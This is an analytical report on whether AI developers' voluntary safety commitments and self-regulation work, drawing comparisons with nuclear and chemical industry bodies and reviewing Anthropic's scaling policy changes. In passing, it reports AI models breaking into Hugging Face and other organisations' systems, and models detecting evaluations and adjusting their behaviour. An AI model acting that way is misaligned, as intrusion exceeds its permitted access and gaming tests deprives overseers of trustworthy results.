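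Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own together. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the model, but he also concedes a point against it. The owners of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a different insurer when the accident happened, so insurance without peer inspection had not been enough to prevent it.

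If a utility still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the federal agency that licenses reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, describes how INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the agency.

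People in the industry tend to leave the NRC's power to close plants out of their explanations of INPO's success. A slide by Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists five reasons why the institute works, including the engagement of chief executives, peer pressure and independence from the regulator, but not that power. Claims Journal likewise credits executives and private peer review instead of federal authority. Most utilities never needed the threat of closure, so these accounts may describe an ordinary year well enough. But INPO's toughest known interventions depended on the NRC, and executives who sat through the private meetings knew it had that power. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, praised INPO as "an important safety complement to - not a substitute for - government", in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

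The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not take them away or base regulatory action on them. But in 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, and in about 12 cases over two years it decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. One of these cases concerned faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. The NRC's notices were public and INPO's warnings were not, so the industry learned of these problems but the public might not have. The GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the utilities.

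INPO's effect on nuclear safety can't be estimated with the precision of the chemical study, because the utilities all joined together, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and government regulation also became stricter after the accident. Much of the evidence also comes from insiders. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) gives a far harsher view, in which the industry resisted fixing known safety problems and the NRC lacked the resources or commitment to force it to. INPO probably improved safety, given how many specific interventions Rees and others document, but the evidence supports the combination of INPO and the NRC and shows little about INPO alone.

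### Which of the conditions does frontier AI meet?

King and Lenox compare the chemical and nuclear cases themselves, and their differences suggest what self-regulation needs.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No: about 180 members and many more companies outside | Yes | Yes |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Measurable conduct | Yes for emissions, because of a federal reporting law | Yes, through inspections and grades | Mostly not |
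| Power to expel or punish | On paper only | Yes, through insurance and the NRC | No |
| Regulator in reserve | Environmental agencies, but none enforcing the codes | Yes, with power over each plant's licence | Partly |
| Little competition between members | No | Yes | No |

AI clearly meets only the first condition. A small group can watch its members closely, and each has enough at stake to make an effort even if others do less. But the group is harder to close than the nuclear one, because a reactor sits on a licensed site, while anyone can run an open-weight model, including a developer's competitors and people who never agreed to any code.

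Trout argues that developers also share a reputation when it comes to catastrophes, since one disaster could turn the public and governments against all of them. The events of June 2026 lend this some support. Two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a developer can also profit from a rival's smaller failures by taking its customers. Nuclear utilities had much less to gain this way because, as King and Lenox note, government regulation limited competition between them.

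A shared reputation can be a poor basis for self-regulation. Fishermen who overfish a lake run out of fish, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if people find out and object. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing the pollution. AI developers are in the same position as the chemical companies when the harm they cause falls on outsiders.

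Measurement is a bigger problem. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made plants report their emissions in pounds, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent unit for unsafe conduct, and the definitions in Europe's and California's incident-reporting laws may not cover even a break-in by a developer's own models. Researchers have scored AI companies on their public promises, but without a comparison group of non-members like the one in the chemical study.

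The closest AI equivalent of INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers. Trout sees the "germ" of an INPO in it but thinks it has a very long way to go. Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to punish one of them can look like a cartel. Independent checking would help more than another code of conduct. *Beyond Training* ranked self-regulation last among four ways of governing AI, but allows that self-regulation's ratings could rise if a consortium set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They consider industry consortia key to the safety record of both aviation and nuclear power, and make five recommendations for AI's consortia and two for national regulators.

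The European Commission can back AI self-regulation with a serious threat, because it can fine developers and restrict their models. California's fines are too small to do this. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could have a model withdrawn within days, but nobody has published what a developer must do to avoid this. INPO could give a utility a clear warning that the NRC would act on a particular fault, but an AI industry body could not give a developer such a warning about the Commerce Department.

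The nuclear comparison is also weak because AI changes faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that reactor technology changes slowly, while a new AI model that can upset earlier risk estimates arrives every few months. An inspector who came every 17 months would miss several generations of models. The utilities could also agree on what a well-run reactor looked like, but AI developers are still working out how to test for some of the dangers they worry about.

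Responsible Care and INPO both followed disasters. Trout thinks that AI companies could organise before one, and that governments should push them to do so through compulsory insurance. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1975 Congress required every reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. This gave each company a direct financial reason to care how the others ran their reactors, yet they did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

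## Do AI developers keep their public promises?

Frontier developers have made four main sets of joint promises. They made the first to the White House in 2023 and the second at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The other two, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Dumfries House Principles, date from the last few months of 2026 and are too new to judge by results. Researchers have scored what companies published after the first two. The scores are mostly low, though they cover only what companies disclose.

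### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to have outsiders do the same. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased models' weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

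The promises were loosely worded. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then available, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had, strictly speaking, promised nothing. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model. Neither version specified how much red-teaming would be enough.

To score the companies, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in them. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately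 scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a high rate of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the 16 companies studied scored 52 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while Apple came last with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks on weights instead of zero, which would raise that average to 23 per cent.

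The individual questions are more informative than the averages.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team models | 8 |
| Red-team models internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed risks in red-teaming | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
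| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Reporting a model's capabilities also advertises it. Every company kept the promise to take part in a forum by joining a single government consortium. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour costs more and can delay a release, and fewer than half of the companies could show that they did it internally.

Even the overall average of 52 per cent is somewhat generous. Companies scored highest, at 92 per cent, on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and earned the points automatically. Those automatic points account for nearly 7 percentage points of the average.

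The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored 37 per cent, below the September average, while the other six July signatories averaged 74 per cent. Those six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the July signatories already had more to show, whereas some later signatories barely developed models and had few weights to protect, so signing early probably did not make a company more careful.

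### What a score based on disclosure can show

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on securing model weights may have had excellent security and not disclosed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three available points, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

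The scores can also overstate how well a company kept a promise, because the researchers gave credit for a relevant step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also does not mean that a company's models are under control. OpenAI came top of the ranking, but 18 months later, in July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face. One incident does not discredit the ranking, especially as OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, but it illustrates that a company can document its safety work and still fail to prevent an accident. Published test results can also be unreliable because, as Rost points out, recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their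 behaviour. A developer could therefore publish its results in full and still unintentionally mislead readers.

The scores are better evidence of whether an outsider could check a promise. For nearly half of the combinations of company and promise, an outsider searching the company's own publications would have found too little to judge whether the promise was kept, and reputation can do little to enforce promises that nobody can check.

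Companies' own claims of success don't fill the gap. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it published documents about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find software bugs but didn't specify whether they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its promises to particular actions. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic complied, but it lets critics dispute specific claims.

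An earlier check by MIT Technology Review found much the same pattern. A year after the first signing, the magazine asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers contained evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of sharing information or rewarding outside reports.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

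At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a risk is too severe to accept, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

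A framework is a public document, so this promise was much easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft that month. It published a final version in August, after missing its own three-month target.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. At least four of the original 16 signatories had therefore still not published one ten months after the deadline.

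The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

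| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The score of 18 per cent is low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Even the imaginary company would lose 46 points, either because the whole industry is behind or because standards developed for aircraft and reactors fit AI imperfectly. SaferAI is also using its own benchmark, since one of the study's authors led the paper that proposed it. The comparison with peers is harder for companies to dismiss, because at least one competitor has already made each of the stronger commitments. The largest gap is in governance, where AI companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for better science.

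The most serious weakness is vagueness. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a way to measure them. Most companies also write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise. This now matters legally because California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

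SaferAI scored only the documents and did not test whether companies follow them.

### Are the scores rising or falling?

The evidence is mixed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies weakened their commitments or made them less specific when they revised their frameworks. Most explained too little for outsiders to tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. Anthropic, which scored highest, later dropped a pledge to pause.

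Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because that edition had new questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored highest, with 95, but had scored only 53 per cent on the White House promises, so a company's rank evidently depends a great deal on what the researchers ask.

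The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has recorded modest improvement among the leading companies. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on their published policies and wider safety practices. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, Anthropic rose from a C to a C+, OpenAI from a D+ to a C+, and Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C. The institute also revised its questions during the year.

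These indexes suggest that the leading developers' safety practices improved a little during 2025, while the industry disclosed less about its models. The reduced disclosure makes the improvement harder for outsiders to confirm, because experts can grade only what companies publish or choose to tell them.

### The White House Accord

The Accord followed a summer in which several developers admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. President Trump and six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (who drafted it), Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed it, but that neither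 company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four commitments. Their original text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

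| Commitment in the Accord | What the companies agreed to do, and by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
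| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

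The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Mascellino notes that the text leaves open whether the commitments will later be turned into law.

The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The December deadlines did not clearly change this. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as binding but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan's term, "voluntary", is more accurate than "binding".

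Reactions differed even among the people closest to the agreement. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord addresses a real weakness. Seven of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit, and governance was the area where the typical company lagged furthest behind its peers' best practice. An internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee are standard remedies. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some of the signatories had already adopted or promised such measures, so the Accord may change little for them.

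Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to check them. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 promises, mainly because of the December dates. It fits the signatories' roles no better, since Nvidia, whose main business is chips, accepted the same duties as OpenAI. Public checking is still the weakest part. Outsiders should be able to see by January whether a company has announced a roadmap, and perhaps whom it has hired as its auditor. But the auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the December deadlines requires a company to publish them. It is also unsettled how independent the auditors will be.

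### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest promises are the least specific. In early December 2026 several developers signed ten principles for responsible AI, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited them to a meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text, and negotiations took about two months. According to LaCasse, the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to stay in control of it. They also cover environmental protection, prudence, fairness and human dignity.

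It is unclear whether the principles bind the companies at all. Compliance would also be very hard to score. Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what counted as protecting children or advancing privacy, and "prudence" is vaguer than either. The principles might still help an employee or a journalist who wants to embarrass a company, particularly if the company has given up human control over an important decision.

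The signatories differ from one agreement to the next. LaCasse names only some of the Dumfries House signatories, so a company marked "not named" below may still have signed.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
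| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not named |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not among the first 16 | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Not named |

### Did the promises change what companies do?

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that these commitments spread testing and reporting that no law required at the time. One such defender, Londono (2026), considers the Accord in many ways a positive step but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute).

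The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence for this defence. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not published such documents before they promised to, and all three did so within days of the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. But the EU's AI Act was already in force, and companies knew that its duties for general-purpose models would begin in August 2025, so some may have been preparing for the law as well as keeping their word. The deadline also carried no penalty, and some companies published nothing.

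The 2023 White House commitments are weaker evidence that promises change what developers do. OpenAI had paid outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, several months before it made its commitments. The commitments could still have helped by spreading red-teaming to companies that did less of it. But at the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published no safety evaluations, and nine had no public evidence of internal red-teaming, though they may have done it privately.

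Critics reply that companies set their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

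The critics are clearly right that companies set the test. In a safety framework, the developer chooses the dangers, the thresholds and the response, and it can rewrite all of them. Similarly, the head of one of the companies covered by the Accord drafted it. The complaint about marking needs qualifying, because universities and non-profits have marked these promises repeatedly and sometimes harshly, though they have had to rely mainly on evidence that the companies chose to publish. An external auditor with access to internal records could do much better if it were free to report its findings.

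The evidence so far suggests that companies are most likely to keep a promise when it has a deadline and a result the public can see, or when keeping it helps sell the product. They have shown much less progress on promises that are expensive and hard for outsiders to check, such as guarding model weights against their own staff. The Accord contains both kinds. A company will probably face awkward questions in January if it hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, but it may face none if it hires one and ignores the advice, because outsiders wouldn't necessarily know.

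## Do a developer's own safety limits survive competition?

A company can publish its test results without losing much ground to its rivals. It loses far more by stopping work on a model it can't make safe, because the rivals can carry on. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop in that situation. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the promise was not useful if only one developer kept it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of three competing developers publicly agreed within nine hours.

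### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly to be defined as the technology developed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

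Anthropic then revised the policy eight times in less than three years. The changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes, and the table shows the most relevant ones.

| Version | Date | Main change to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggers more testing instead of stricter safeguards |
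| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with public goals, risk reports and promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may still pause in cases the policy doesn't cover |
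| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's outside trustees request an external review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees see the full risk reports |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first applied level 3 to a model. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be correct, but a company that relaxes a standard just as it takes effect will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

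Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a much bigger change. It presents the problem as one of collective action. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet and that it was changing the policy in anticipation.

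In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled this, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, the higher levels might require protections that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

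The last reason is the most revealing, because the original promise was meant for exactly the case in which a model needed safeguards that the company didn't have. If those safeguards are impossible for now, the promise requires a long pause, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when such a pause began to look likely. However, it also considered keeping the wording and quietly defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Admitting that it would not keep the promise was more honest and gave critics something definite to object to.

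### What replaced the pause

The new policy requires three kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards and research, such as keeping central records of all critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not "hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify continuing. In some cases an external reviewer then publishes an assessment of the report.

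Defenders of the change can argue that these duties are easier to check than the old promise. Under the earlier policy, an outsider couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and sometimes Anthropic couldn't either. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report has appeared within six months. The rules for external review are also fairly strict. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly unredacted report, and they may criticise the company's conduct during the review. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, while the White House Accord sets no such deadline for publishing its auditors' findings.

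But outsiders can now check mainly whether Anthropic has explained its decisions, because they have no firm rule for judging the decisions themselves. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the trustees must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. External review is compulsory if Anthropic judges both that a model is "highly capable" and that the public version of the report leaves out important information. In February 2026 none of its models met that test. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to require a review, but it may be private.

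Version 3.4 has a demanding definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The July revision clarified that a model does not qualify if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic itself decides whether this counts as a doubling, and therefore whether the strictest parts of its policy apply.

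### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model. The answer depends on what it knows about its rivals.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
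| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else, including a competitor racing ahead with weak safeguards | Nothing firm, though since April 2026 it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing |

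The last row describes the most likely situation in a close race, and the one where the 2023 promise would have made the most difference. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which row applies. The first two promises apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the company is free to continue when it is uncertain.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their limits depend on other developers before Anthropic did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It presents its safeguards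 as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest procedure, since the company must announce any retreat and risks embarrassment each time. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If each company only has to stay slightly ahead of a weaker rival, all of them can gradually lower their standards while keeping their promises. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's appendix includes a promise to match competitors' improvements, but only those cheap enough to copy.

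### Why racing pays

A simple game shows why these clauses exist. Two developers each choose whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it. If both hold back, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gains 1. The table shows one developer's gain for each combination of choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
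| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, racing earns a developer more whatever the other does, 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or greedy. A developer that holds back out of principle while the other races gets 0, the worst result in the table. Anthropic made this argument for giving up its unconditional promise.

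With a penalty of 2 for racing, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing now earns 2 against a cautious rival, where holding back earns 3, and −1 against a racing rival, where holding back earns 0. Any penalty above 1 is enough if the developer is certain to receive it. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 averages 1 per violation, and the developer does equally well by racing or holding back.

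The penalty could come from recruits and customers instead of a court. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice is rewarded because talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, and that competitors then copy it. He calls this a "race to the top". If holding back earned a developer more than 1 in extra recruits and customers, it would be the better choice without any law. Amodei, who has seen the recruitment from the inside, considers these effects very strong. But Anthropic's own policy revision suggests that they weren't strong enough to support a unilateral pause.

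Another solution is a conditional promise. Suppose the rival promises to hold back if the first developer does, and can see what the first developer does before acting. Racing no longer earns the first developer 4, because the rival races too and both get 1. Holding back earns 3, so the first developer holds back. This works without an outside authority, as long as the rival's promise is credible.

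Companies can't easily see what their rivals are doing, because training happens inside private data centres. A developer could promise restraint while secretly continuing to train. If the rival detects this in time with probability *d*, the cheat earns 1 when caught and 4 when not, or 4 − 3*d* on average. Honest restraint earns 3, so cheating earns more on average when *d* is below one third.

False alarms make the promise of restraint harder to keep. If the rival wrongly concludes with probability *f* that an honest developer is racing, it races in response and the honest developer gets nothing. Restraint therefore earns only 3 − 3*f*, and it beats cheating only if *d* − *f* is more than one third. For example, when inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of honest firms, restraint earns 2.7 and cheating 2.2. If they wrongly accuse 40 per cent instead, restraint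 earns only 1.8, so the developer does better by cheating. Anthropic has had trouble interpreting tests on its own models, which suggests that it would be difficult to tell a careful competitor from a careless one.

Unlike the companies in the game, real developers compete repeatedly, so a company that races today may face retaliation at the next release, which makes restraint easier. There are also more than two of them, which makes restraint harder, since a promise between two American companies doesn't restrain a third in China. The table also includes only what the companies gain, though outsiders may suffer if both race, or if just one does.

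### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Competition was intense at the time. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of organisations first and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days.

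Nine days later Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the faster pace of AI research and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet. "Pacing" meant taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, and he did not ask companies to stop training. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

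His plan had three steps. First, each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through testing before release, to a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

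The plan matches the game quite closely. Its evaluators would let each company see whether the others were holding back, and its second step is the mutual promise. Embedding evaluators also went further than Anthropic's July policy, under which external reviewers read a finished report instead of watching the work.

The other leaders mostly endorsed the essay and proposed little themselves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed ninety minutes later. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman was the most specific. He said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and added that the company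 didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slower race. That interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be wrong, and OpenAI endorsed the plan too.

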